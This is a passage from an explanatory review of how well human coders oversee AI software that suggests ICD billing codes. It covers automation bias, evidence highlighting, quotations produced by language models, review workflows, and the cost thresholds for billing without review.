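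Knowing about the problem may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked on six cases. Those who received wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received only unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

### Time targets and long lists

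A 1,500-word discharge summary takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and coders in NHS Scotland have seven or eight minutes for the whole case. Their summaries may well be shorter, but a coder on that schedule cannot read a long record in full and also check a list of codes. Dai and colleagues report an average of 22 minutes for an inpatient record in Taiwan, which leaves more time for both.

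When time is short, coders probably drop the search for missing codes first, because they can finish the list on the screen without it. Some of the faster participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment dealt with all the suggestions first and then scanned the rest of the text. A coder who works this way and runs out of time will have checked every suggestion but done little searching for missing codes.

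Experiments only partly support blaming time pressure for missed errors. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the overall evidence as inconsistent and concludes that the effect may depend on the task. It also mentions that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify. A coder checking a long patient record would face that difficulty even with plenty of time.

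Long lists of plausible codes can also make errors easier to miss. Remer warns that software may flag so many phrases that the coder overlooks an important one. Cook and colleagues found that their model tended to propose too many codes. They recommend making it more precise to reduce the work of review, but they did not measure that work. In the mammography study, readers took 34 seconds per case when the AI showed four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds when it showed none.

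People may also respond to many prompts by ignoring them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. A coder who did the same would dismiss correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. A long list of suggestions can therefore lead to errors whether the coder accepts nearly all of them or dismisses too many.

### Loss of practice

Coders who mostly review suggestions get less practice at building a list of codes from the record, the skill they need to find a missing code. The most direct evidence that skills can fade comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time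 in the three months after.

Patients or seasonal conditions may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss. The doctors may also have kept their skill but become less attentive. A hospital might restore their attention quickly by changing the routine, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

Coders who have never coded by hand may be at greater risk, because they have no manual skill to fall back on. Remer argues that new coders need a period of manual coding before they use the software. She also reports that several highly regarded coders have to resist the urge to leave the work to the computer and force themselves to read the text it has not highlighted. These are one consultant's observations, and there seem to be no before-and-after measurements of how well coders work without software.

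### How many errors remain

The number of errors left on the final list depends on both the software and the coder. Let W be the average number of wrong suggestions per stay and M the average number of missing ones. Let c be the chance that the coder catches a wrong suggestion, and d the chance that the coder finds a missing one. A wrong suggestion stays on the list with probability 1 − c, so on average W(1 − c) of them remain. In the same way, M(1 − d) codes are still missing. Together:

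remaining errors per stay = W(1 − c) + M(1 − d)

The formula also holds when a confusing record produces several errors at once, because averages can be added whether or not errors occur together. It leaves out errors that the coder introduces, for example by deleting a correct suggestion. All the figures in the table below are invented.

| | W | M | c | d | Wrong codes left | Codes still missing | Total |
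|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| New software, same attention | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| New software, less attention | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| New software, much less attention | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The new software makes five errors per stay instead of eight. If the coder stays equally attentive, the final list has a third fewer errors than before. If the coder becomes somewhat less attentive, almost all of this improvement is lost, and if attention drops a lot, the final list is worse than before.

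If coders catch a smaller share of errors after the software improves, the best reviewers lose a larger share of the benefit. A coder who catches 90% of errors misses 10%. If better software halves the number of errors but the coder then catches only 80%, the coder misses twice the share of half as many errors, and the final list is no better. For a coder who caught only 40% to begin with, the same ten-point drop would cancel a small part of the gain.

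Nobody knows what c and d are for professional coders. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they planted wrong codes among the software's suggestions, or removed right ones, and counted how many of these errors professional coders caught. Gao and colleagues ran a different test, planting errors in the doctors' lists of diagnoses. Until someone runs such an experiment on the software's suggestions, a hospital can measure how accurate its software is but can only guess how many of the remaining errors its coders correct.

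The two chances also affect how many codes the software should show. Levy and colleagues advise developers to fill in fewer suggestions and make sure they are right. Taib's colleagues, by contrast, advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms, though they do not want more marks on the screen. By the formula, if each extra correct code comes with k extra wrong ones, showing them reduces the total number of errors only when

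k(1 − c) < 1 − d

Participants in Levy and colleagues' study kept 33% of the improper mentions and overlooked 42% of the mentions that had no suggestion. At those rates, an extra correct suggestion would be worth showing if it came with no more than about 1.3 wrong ones. This estimate assumes that the coder accepts the extra correct code and checks the rest of the list as carefully as before.

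## Whether marking the supporting text helps coders find errors

To check a suggested code, a coder has to find the words in the record that justify it, which researchers call the code's evidence span. For the woman's recent heart attack, the span might be "NSTEMI one week before admission". A list of codes alone doesn't show where the evidence is, so many systems mark the text behind each suggestion.

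The main argument for marking text is that it saves time. Coders must otherwise search the documentation by hand to check each suggested code, as Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. Marked text can also expose an error immediately. In the earlier example of a missed negation, marking the whole phrase "No evidence of pulmonary embolism" would reveal the mistake, but marking only "pulmonary embolism" would make the wrong code look well supported.

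### How software chooses the words

A classifier such as PLM-ICD gives each code a score but no reason, so a second calculation has to estimate which words the score depended on. The simplest method marks the tokens with the highest attention weights, which the classifier has already computed for each code. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) was an early example.

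Attention weights can highlight the wrong text because they apply to the vectors inside the model, and the vector for one token also carries information about its neighbors. Edin and colleagues suspect that models store some of this information at punctuation marks. In their test text, tokens without letters or digits often ranked high in attention, though they made up only 6% of the evidence that human coders had marked, compared with 32% of the text as a whole.

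Another method, input times gradient, starts from the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. The gradient measures how much the code's score would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. The program multiplies each number by its gradient, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. If a token had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients 0.3 and 0.4, the products would be 0.6 and −0.4, and the result would be √(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.72.

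Edin and colleagues noticed that the two methods tend to fail on different tokens, so they multiplied the results and called the product AttInGrad:

AttInGrad score = attention weight × length of (input × gradient)

The table applies it to a one-sentence note and the code I21.4. All the values are invented.

| Token | Attention weight | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTEMI | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.288 |
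| one | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| week | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| before | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| admission | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| . | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

Attention alone, with a threshold of 0.1, would mark "NSTEMI", "week" and the full stop. AttInGrad, with a threshold of 0.05, marks only "NSTEMI" and "week". The coder still has to read the whole sentence, because "week" without "one" does not show that the heart attack happened within the 28-day limit.

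A language model can instead give a quotation for each code. Quotations are easier to read than scattered words, but the model generates them the same way as the rest of its answer, so a quotation may differ from the record or may not be what led the model to the code.

### What professional coders marked

To score marked text, researchers need records in which people have marked the evidence. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) provided the first public set of such records. Four professional coders coded MIMIC-III admissions from scratch and highlighted the text that supported each code. Two specialists in inpatient billing covered 302 admissions and marked *sufficient* evidence, or enough to justify each code. Coders normally do this, ignoring later mentions to save time. Two specialists in billing for doctors' services covered 52 of the same admissions and tried to mark *complete*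 evidence, or every passage that supported a code. They marked about 107 spans per admission, compared with 13 for the inpatient pair.

Even professional coders often marked different words at first. Each pair tested its agreement on three records using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The inpatient pair scored 0.53 and the other pair 0.24. Both scores rose above 0.95 after the coders reviewed their differences, many of which came from marking the same condition in different places. Some of the final marked passages are also too short. For one patient, a coder marked only "effusions" where Cheng and colleagues considered "bilateral pleural effusions" correct.

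These habits affect any score based on the data. If a coder marked the first mention of high blood pressure and the software marks the third, the software loses points for evidence that is just as good.

On the 61 test documents, AttInGrad raised the F1 score for overlap with the coders' marks to 41.5%, from 36.6% with attention alone. Attention alone marked nothing for 21% of the codes, and AttInGrad reduced this to 3%. A model trained on the coders' marks reached 42.2% with attention, so Edin and colleagues nearly matched it without training on marked evidence.

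The software is better at marking single words than phrases. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 spans and found that their best model marked 30 of 33 one-word spans exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it marked "compartment" instead of "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". A coder could find the right passage from that one word, but the missing words include the side of the body, which the coder needs to catch an error such as a right-knee code for pain in the left knee.

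### How closely the software matched the coders

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, looked at the same 61 documents and reasoned that marked text need not match the evidence exactly if it leads the coder to the right passage. The best model marked at least one correct word in roughly 80% of the documents' 586 evidence spans.

The table shows how they classified the matches, with the average confidence score that this model gave the codes in each class.

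| Match | What the model marked | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same words as the coders | 0.61 |
| Proximate | Part of every passage the coders marked, with any extra words within ten tokens | 0.50 |
| Partial | Some correct words, but it missed a passage or marked words farther away | 0.69 |
| None | Only words the coders had not marked | 0.47 |
| Empty | Nothing | Under 0.01 |

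The 80% covers the exact, proximate and partial matches, so it includes cases where the model found only one word of a long phrase. However, two of the researchers read the marked words in the "none" class, which counted as failures, and judged that 46% meant the same as the coders' evidence, usually because the model had marked another mention. They had only basic medical knowledge and compared the words without their context.

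Partial matches had a higher average confidence score (0.69) than exact matches, so a coder can't take a high score as a sign that the marked text is precise. The scores also varied widely within each class.

Beckh and colleagues also compared 50 trained models and found that they missed more codes when they marked fewer words. The length of the human evidence made little difference. The finding about missed codes concerns recall and does not show whether a proposed code with a short span is more likely to be wrong, so it does not justify treating a short span on the screen as a warning.

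### Marked text for wrong codes

All of these scores measure how well the software marks evidence for codes known to be right. A coder also needs to see when a suggested code lacks support. Beckh and colleagues could not evaluate wrong suggestions, because the coders had marked no evidence for codes that did not apply. They recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions their evaluation leaves out.

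The 586 cases also include 212 in which a coder would never have seen the right code, because the best model's confidence score for it was below the threshold of 0.5. If the model marked a correct word in 80% of all 586 cases, its success rate on the 374 codes it proposed could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%.

A simple calculation shows why the wrong suggestions matter. Suppose 60% of the suggestions are right, and a coder keeps every suggestion whose marked text looks convincing. Let a be the share of right suggestions with convincing text and b the share of wrong ones. Then

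share of kept codes that are right = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b)

With a at 80%, the result depends entirely on b:

| Wrong suggestions with convincing text (b) | Kept codes that are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 20% | 86% |

In the first row, the coder's list is no more precise than the software's, and the coder has also discarded a fifth of the correct codes. The match with human evidence gives some information about *a* but none about *b*.

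For some errors, b is probably fairly high. If the software proposed I25.2, the code for an old heart attack, it might well mark "NSTEMI", the same word it would mark for I21.4. When one of Yuan and colleagues' models mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for the diabetes test, marked text would have led the coder to a real laboratory value. Beckh and colleagues found that models sometimes marked a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". If nobody has documented the disease, a marked drug name could make the diagnosis look supported.

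Researchers distinguish between whether an explanation is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces people, and whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes a debate in which one side showed that attention can misrepresent a model's reasoning and the other replied that the result is often plausible anyway. But a plausible explanation can hide an error from a coder. If the model proposed heart failure because of an administrative phrase, a faithful display would mark that phrase and make the mistake obvious. A display that was only plausible might instead mark a mention of swollen legs, which would make the code look supported.

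Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may persuade coders to accept wrong suggestions. They want researchers to give more weight to faithfulness, which they tested by measuring how the model's output depends on the marked words. AttInGrad was more faithful than attention on both measures. But faithfulness does not solve the problem of I25.2, because the model may actually have relied on "NSTEMI" and ignored the date.

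Beckh and colleagues also warn of over-trust, and of the opposite danger that people reject useful output because an algorithm produced it. They did not test their displays with coders, so their results do not show which happens more often.

### How coders and lay people judged the explanations

An older experiment shows that the reader's training matters a great deal. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022), a group of two people without coding experience and a group of six certified coders rated the same short excerpts from MIMIC-III notes as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. Each of the two models tested supplied one excerpt for each of the 3,813 codes that both had proposed.

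The first model chose its excerpts by attention. The second, a much simpler model trained to imitate a large one, used its own word weights. For both, the program found the four-word phrase with the highest average weight and added five words on each side.

| Excerpts rated informative or highly informative | Lay annotators | Professional coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 80% | 62% |
| Simpler model | 57% | 9% |

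The lay annotators accepted far more excerpts. For a tooth decay code, both excerpts mentioned dental extractions but not decay. Someone without training might consider that good evidence, but a coder knows that dentists also remove teeth for other reasons. The two groups agreed on only 39% of the attention excerpts that at least one of them called highly informative.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the system still needs professional coders, which seems right. Their result is also a reason for caution in hospitals where doctors or secretaries do the coding, though those staff probably know more medicine than the lay annotators did.

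The experiment does not show that the professionals would have caught wrong codes. The raters judged whether an excerpt explained a code, not whether the patient's record supported it, and they did not have the rest of the record. Kim and colleagues also did not report separate ratings for right and wrong codes, so an "irrelevant" rating could mean that the excerpt poorly explained a right code or that it correctly cast doubt on a wrong one. They acknowledge that they did not test the excerpts in real coding work, where coders might have less time for each one.

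### Quotations from language models

More recent systems train a language model to quote its evidence before it assigns codes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, call their version span-centric learning. Few records have marked evidence, so they trained small models on about 200 documents that did and roughly 150,000 short phrases paired with codes. Some phrases came from the alphabetical index that coders use. Language models extracted others from hospital notes and wrote the rest for codes that had no examples.

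In the first version of the paper, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way found 74% of the human-marked evidence in MDACE, compared with 70% when trained on the documents without the extra phrases. These figures are not comparable with the F1 scores for AttInGrad, because another language model, instructed to be lenient, judged the matches by meaning.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model's quotations with the evidence that professional coders had marked, and the micro-F1 score for the codes rose from 59.3% to 78.0%. They present this as a sign of what people could achieve by correcting the evidence, but it is closer to an upper limit, because the coders who marked the evidence had already worked through the whole record. A reviewer would have to do much the same work to supply it.

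In the experiment, correct evidence also did not guarantee a correct code. With the coders' own evidence, precision was 83%, so about one code in six was still wrong. Some of these errors may come from spans that lack a detail such as "acute" or "bilateral". Even so, a coder who confirms that a quotation is real still has to compare the quotation with the code.

Zhang and colleagues report that 98.9% of the quotations appeared word for word in the record. If a record has 13 quotations, the MDACE average, and the failures are independent, about 13% of records would contain at least one quotation that a coder could not find by searching. Most of the untraceable quotations they inspected had only small changes, such as "Astha" for "Asthma". But a small change can remove information. In one case the model wrote "ventricular fibrillation" where the note had "vtach/vfib arrest", leaving out a second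 dangerous heart rhythm and the cardiac arrest.

An accurate quotation can also conflict with another part of the note. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a synthetic note about a tennis player, the model correctly quoted "Right wrist sprain" and assigned the matching code, but the note's examination section describes tenderness in the *left* wrist. A coder who read only the quotation would have no reason to ask the doctor which wrist was injured. The system that Chen and colleagues built around the code book reduces the risk that the software will miss such a contradiction, because the model that checks each code receives the full note as well as the quoted passage.

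### Requiring evidence before accepting a code

Software can at least check that a quotation exists. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on 36 short invented cases based on German doctors' fees. A language model had to decide whether each billed service was supported, contradicted or missing required information. If it answered "supported" or "contradicted" without a word-for-word quotation, the program discarded the answer and recorded the item as incomplete.

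Across four models and two versions of the system, this rule blocked 21 answers, 19 of which were correct. In one case, a model correctly identified that the note ruled out an examination the doctor had billed, but gave no quotation. The rule can therefore create extra work for a reviewer without catching many errors. An irrelevant quotation can also pass, because the rule requires only a single matching letter or digit, as Hölter and colleagues note.

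Another part of their design addresses missing support more directly. For each service, the program gave the model a list of details that the record had to contain. For fourteen services, the record lacked at least one required detail. With the list, the four models recognized 13, 5, 14 and 12 of these cases, compared with 7, 0, 11 and 11 without it. A similar list for I21.4 could require a date for the heart attack, so that the software would report a missing date instead of marking "NSTEMI" and leaving the coder to notice the gap. The test cases were few and simple, though, and someone would have to write such lists for tens of thousands of ICD codes. Hölter and colleagues did not test the system with human reviewers either.

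A code can be correct even when a model finds no supporting text for it. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for evidence of the codes the hospital had assigned, and it found none for 20.6% of them. Many of these codes may have been correct, with their evidence in documents that the hospital did not release. A coder who sees no marked text should look for evidence elsewhere in the record before deleting the code.

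### Diagnoses with no marked text

Marking text can't help coders find a diagnosis that the software missed, because the software marks text only for the codes it proposes. Marking may even make the omission harder to notice, as highlighted suggestions seem to have done in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

Software could also mark evidence for codes just below the threshold, since the calculation works for any code the model has learned. In Beckh and colleagues' test, this would have let the coder find some of the 212 cases the model did not propose. It would also have shown the coder more wrong codes, each with its own marked text.

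Which documents the system reads also limits how much marking can help. In MDACE, 87% of the inpatient evidence was in discharge summaries and most of the rest was in doctors' notes and radiology reports, but the pair who looked for complete evidence found only 28% of theirs in the summaries. A system that reads and marks only the summary will therefore usually lead an inpatient coder to a valid passage, but it can't show a diagnosis that appears only in a radiology report, such as the bile duct stone in Remer's example.

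## How the order of work and the choice of cases affect oversight

A hospital can change which errors its coders catch without changing the software, by choosing when coders see the software's codes and which cases they see. There are four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the coder sees, and when | What happens if the coder does nothing | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
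| List to choose from | The record and a list of unselected codes, from the start | No code goes on the bill | Codes that are not on the list, and near misses picked from it |
| Codes already filled in | The record and a finished draft, from the start | The whole draft goes on the bill | Wrong suggestions and missing codes |
| Coder first, software second | Only the record, then a list of differences | The coder's own codes go on the bill | Errors that the coder and the software share |
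| Automatic billing of confident cases | Nothing for confident cases | The software's codes go on the bill | Any error in a case with a high score |

In the earlier example of the woman with pneumonia, which uses invented scores, the software gave 0.62 to I25.2 (an old heart attack), 0.55 to heart failure, which she did not have, and 0.38 to I21.4, the recent heart attack that she did have.

A coder who is shown the six highest-scoring codes sees both heart attack codes and has to pick one, which is a good reason to look up the date. If the software instead fills in every code that scores above 0.5, the draft contains I25.2 and heart failure but not I21.4. The coder then has to delete two codes and add a third that nothing on the screen points to.

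In the third arrangement, the coder works from the record alone and then compares the result with the software's list. A coder who had entered the right four codes would see I25.2 and heart failure flagged as possible omissions, and could reject both. A coder who had overlooked the heart attack would also see I25.2 flagged, and although that code is wrong, checking it would lead the coder to the passage about the heart attack. With automatic billing, all three errors would reach Medicare if the case as a whole scored high enough.

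Nobody appears to have tested all four arrangements with the same coders and records. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, participants, mostly medical students, overlooked more of the unmarked conditions when the software had already filled in the others, which is a reason to be wary of filled-in codes. Having coders assign their own codes before they see the software's avoids that problem, but the hospital then loses most of the time it bought the software to save.

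### Software as a second reader

Gan and colleagues recommend the third arrangement for reducing under-coding. The software would run as soon as the coder finished a case and prompt the coder to check any high-confidence code missing from their list. Their example is a model whose highest-scoring code is right 95% of the time.

The share of the software's flags that are right can be much lower than 95%, because the highest-scoring code is usually an obvious one that the coder has already entered, which leaves nothing to flag. Suppose the top code is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the coder has already entered it in 930 of them. In the other 50 cases the top code is wrong, and the coder has entered the same wrong code in two of them. The software then flags 20 right codes and 48 wrong ones, so only 29% of its flags are right.

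A Korean hospital has used a simpler second check in routine work. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) describes a program that applies 96 fixed rules to laboratory results, drugs, procedures and codes every night. In the morning it emails coders a list of doubtful cases so they can correct them before the claim goes out. One rule flags cases coded as fluid around the lung with no record of drainage or similar treatment, because the payer often rejects such claims.

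From July 2025 to June 2026, the program checked 17,138 diagnoses and stays and flagged 576. Coders confirmed that 50 of the flags (8.7%) were errors. The last column below combines these counts with the coders' estimates of how long each type of flag took to review.

| Type of flag | Flags | Confirmed errors | Approximate review time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient had the condition on admission | 82 | 20 | 4 minutes |
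| Unusually costly stay, possible missing diagnosis | 134 | 17 | 1.3 to 2.6 hours |
| Acute kidney injury | 165 | 4 | 3.4 to 6.9 hours |
| Other diagnoses that the payer often rejects | 195 | 9 | 22 minutes |

The rules therefore differ greatly in value, which the overall 8.7% does not show. The flags about admission take little time, while the kidney rule takes most of a working day for each error it finds. An hour or two may still be well spent on a costly stay with a missing diagnosis. The total workload was small, about 1 to 1.5 hours a week for the whole department.

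The department that built the program also decided which flags were real errors, with no independent check. Shin and Hwang could not measure how many errors the rules missed, because the payer had not finished its own review.

### Three other designs for assisted coding

Gan and colleagues also propose three ways software could help during coding. They did not test any of these with coders, and they recommend user studies that measure trust as well as speed and accuracy.

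In the *sequential* design, the software suggests one code at a time and uses the coder's answer to choose the next. After the coder confirms I21.4, for example, the software could lower the score of I25.2. This design also suits coding rules about the order of codes and about which codes belong together. But a wrong answer early on could distort later suggestions, and when the suggestions end, the coder might assume the list is complete.

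The *recall* design gives the coder a multiple-choice list, which should contain the right codes and be as short as possible. Grouping related codes would make it quicker to read. In one version, the software assigns high-confidence codes itself and shows the coder only the doubtful ones. That saves work, but it makes part of every case automatic coding, and the coder might never review a high-confidence mistake such as I25.2.

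In the *parent-code* design, the software proposes only the first three characters and the coder supplies the rest. Gan and colleagues cite a model with F1 scores of 69.0% micro and 29.1% macro for parent codes, compared with 58.4% and 10.5% for all codes. (They swap the micro and macro labels, apparently by mistake.) The design makes the coder look for the detail that software often gets wrong. A coder who sees only the category for joint pain has to find out which knee hurts. The design would not help with the heart attack, because I21 and I25 are different parent codes.

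### How many codes to show

A lower threshold puts more codes on the screen. In interviews with Gao and colleagues, coders who had tried CliniCoCo tended to prefer a slightly lower threshold than the default. Gao and colleagues suggest that the coders did not fully trust the software and wanted to do less searching themselves.

Longer lists of suggestions give coders more codes to reject, and the number for each right code gained rises quickly. In the Danish study by Edin and colleagues, the five highest-scoring full codes included 78.4% of those that staff had assigned, the top ten 86.0% and the top fifteen 89.2%. Cases had about two codes each, so going from five suggestions to ten adds about one right code for every 33 extra codes shown, and going from ten to fifteen adds one for every 78. The true numbers are somewhat lower, because staff had left out many codes that the record supported.

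If a coder would find 60% of the missing codes without help, then by the earlier rule, going from five suggestions to ten would reduce errors only if the coder rejected about 99% of the extra wrong codes. That may be realistic for far-fetched suggestions, but much less so for plausible ones.

Hiding doubtful suggestions can also lead people to miss diagnoses. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some of the clinicians, the researchers withheld 28 of 135 AI predictions, chosen because almost all of them were wrong. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. The researchers knew which predictions were bad, whereas a threshold used in practice would also hide some good ones.

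### When skipping review pays

The threshold for automatic billing applies to whole cases, and a hospital can set it by comparing costs. Let q be the chance that a case is right, L the cost of an error that reaches the bill, R the cost of a review, and c the chance that the review catches an error.

Without review, the expected loss is (1 − q)L. With review, the hospital pays R and still loses (1 − q)(1 − c)L from errors that the coder misses. Skipping the review is cheaper when

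(1 − q)L < R + (1 − q)(1 − c)L

which simplifies to

(1 − q) × c × L < R

Suppose a review costs $10, an error costs $500 and the coder catches 80% of errors. If q is the probability that a code is correct, a review prevents an average loss of (1 − q) × $400. Skipping the review saves money only if that amount is less than $10, so q must exceed 97.5%. Changing just one of these figures can change that threshold substantially.

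| Assumption | Skip review only if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| R = $10, L = $500, c = 0.8 | 97.5% |
| An error costs $4,632, like the woman's heart attack code | 99.7% |
| An error costs $100 | 87.5% |
| A review costs $30 | 92.5% |
| The coder catches only 40% of errors | 95.0% |

In the last row, skipping the review does less harm only because the coder is less careful and catches fewer errors. The hospital might do better to improve the review than to skip it. The formula assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into a correct case, although the interns who used CliniCoCo ended up with worse lists than the software alone. If review introduced errors into 1% of correct cases, the required q in the first row would fall to 96.3%.

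The value of L depends on whose losses the hospital counts. An over-coded heart attack costs Medicare $4,632, which the hospital keeps unless an external audit recovers it. A hospital that counted only its own losses might set L close to zero for such errors and let them through.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a more general version of the rule, for documents other than medical records. This version minimizes the combined cost of errors and review, but also limits the risk for each group of documents separately. If no threshold meets all the limits, the software does not qualify for automatic processing, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. A hospital could set such limits for each specialty, so that good results in radiology would not hide bad ones in surgery. The proposal is theoretical and still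 needs a study with human reviewers.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The formula works only if q is accurate. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that a model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match its actual accuracy, so 98% of cases that score 0.98 should be right.

Suppose 1,000 cases have that score, with the same costs as before. If the score is accurate, 20 cases are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $10,000 and save $8,000, so the hospital is right to skip the review. If only 90% of the cases are right, 100 are wrong, and review would save $40,000 for the same $10,000. Skipping it would then lose the hospital $30,000.

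Some coding models are well calibrated for single codes. Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on MIMIC-IV and found that scores and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average. But this average may overstate how well calibrated the models are. Each stay had 7,942 possible codes and only about 16 correct ones, so easy rejections would dominate any average over all the codes.

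A hospital also needs a score for the whole case, and errors add up over a long list of codes. If the errors are independent, a case score of 97.5% would require 99.8% per code for a stay with fourteen codes, and 98.7% per code for a stay with two. The case score also has to allow for diagnoses that the software left out, which this calculation doesn't cover.

Scores can also be calibrated to what staff usually code rather than to what is correct, because a model like the Danish one learns from staff coding. A high score for a whole case then means that staff would probably have produced the same list of codes, with the same omissions.

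### Which cases to send to coders

If scores are informative, low-scoring cases should contain more errors. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of software that labels findings in radiology reports, supports this. The researchers chose score thresholds on half of their test sentences and applied them to the other half, and the software's labels were less accurate on the reports that went to manual review.

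Chen and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they simulated the review of hospital stays coded by PLM-ICD. They weighted each error by the payment weights of the stays in which the code involved usually appears, and assumed that reviewers corrected every error.

| How the 20% of stays for review were chosen | Reduction in weighted error | F1 score after review |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.0% | 67.8% |
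| Lowest confidence | 19.7% | 67.9% |
| Highest estimated payment risk | 43.2% | 74.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to financial risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because choosing stays by confidence did not improve the ordinary F1 score either. The risk estimate is a sum over all the codes in a stay, so it probably favors stays with many codes, which have more errors to correct. Those stays also take longer to review, so reviewing a fifth of the stays may take well over a fifth of the coders' time.

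The 43.2% is not a saving in dollars. When the researchers removed each of 20 highly weighted codes from the stays that had them, removing only six of the codes ever changed the US payment group. The benefit also falls to 30.2% if reviewers leave 30% of the errors uncorrected. Even so, the simulation is a good argument for considering an error's cost as well as its likelihood.

### How much coding could be automatic

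Edin and colleagues estimate that their model could automate about half of the coding in eastern Denmark, based on the 54.6% of cases in which it chose exactly the same disease categories as hospital staff. For full codes, a version trained on fewer patients matched staff in 33.2% of cases.

Neither figure is the share of cases that a hospital could safely bill without review. The researchers found the matching cases by comparing the model's codes with the staff's, which a hospital can't do before anyone has coded the case. The hospital would have to pick them out by their scores, and Edin and colleagues do not report how well that would work. Staff also left out secondary diagnoses so often that some of the matches must be cases where the model missed the same diagnoses. Edin and colleagues describe automating half the workload "with human review", which is closer to assisted coding.

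Gan and colleagues make a more general case for dividing the work. They cite a 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, which suggested that giving each case to either a person or an AI works better than having the AI advise the person. If the same is true of coding, a hospital could avoid some automation bias by letting software finish the easy cases and having coders do the others without suggestions.

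Easy cases are hard to find among inpatients. Only about 1% of the MIMIC-IV stays that Gan and colleagues examined had a single three-character code, and more than half had at least six. A hospital therefore cannot pick out simple stays by looking for one disease. One error is enough to make a coder reopen the case, so a list that is 90% right may save little reading. Gan and colleagues drew these conclusions from older classifiers, but GPT-5 got only 1% of code lists completely right in Soni and colleagues' test.

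Outpatient visits look more promising. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, two clinicians and a commercial program coded diagnoses from 100 outpatient letters, using a classification other than ICD. The clinicians did slightly better than the program, and both did notably better when the text contained only one diagnosis.

A strict threshold may leave very few cases to automate if the model is weak. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports results on MIMIC-IV for a hospital triage model, which did not assign billing codes. The model was right in 35% of all cases. At a threshold of 0.8, only 3% of cases passed, and the model was right in 93% of those. At 0.95, accuracy reached 98.6%, above the 97.5% in the cost example, but only 0.9% of cases passed. Many more cases would pass with a more accurate model.

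### Hospitals that already bill without review

Some hospitals already use automatic coding, mainly for simple visits. *Autonomous Coding 2025* (Seamons and Blauer, 2025), a report from the health-software research firm KLAS, found it most common in radiology and emergency departments. Customers said it improved workflow and accuracy, but users of every product also found gaps in what it could do. The report is independent of the vendors, but it is based on customers' experience and did not check their bills.

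GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that software suggesting codes for review is widespread and that autonomous coding is newer. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. The report's only example of results comes from a developer, which claimed more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital system and savings of over $1 million a year in the emergency departments.

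Other companies publish similar figures:

- Solventum reports that 91% of one customer's cases qualified for automation in early 2026, that up to 74% actually went through automatically, and that accuracy was 95%.
- Innovaccer designed its product to code about 80% of encounters without people and send the rest to coders, according to Pennic (2026), in *Innovaccer Launches Flow Capture to Bring Autonomous AI to Medical Coding*.
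- Nair, in *Coding Automation Transformed*, is more cautious. Nair, an executive at the coding company AGS Health, puts the usual share at 30% to 40% at first, even in radiology and emergency departments, and at 50% or more later.

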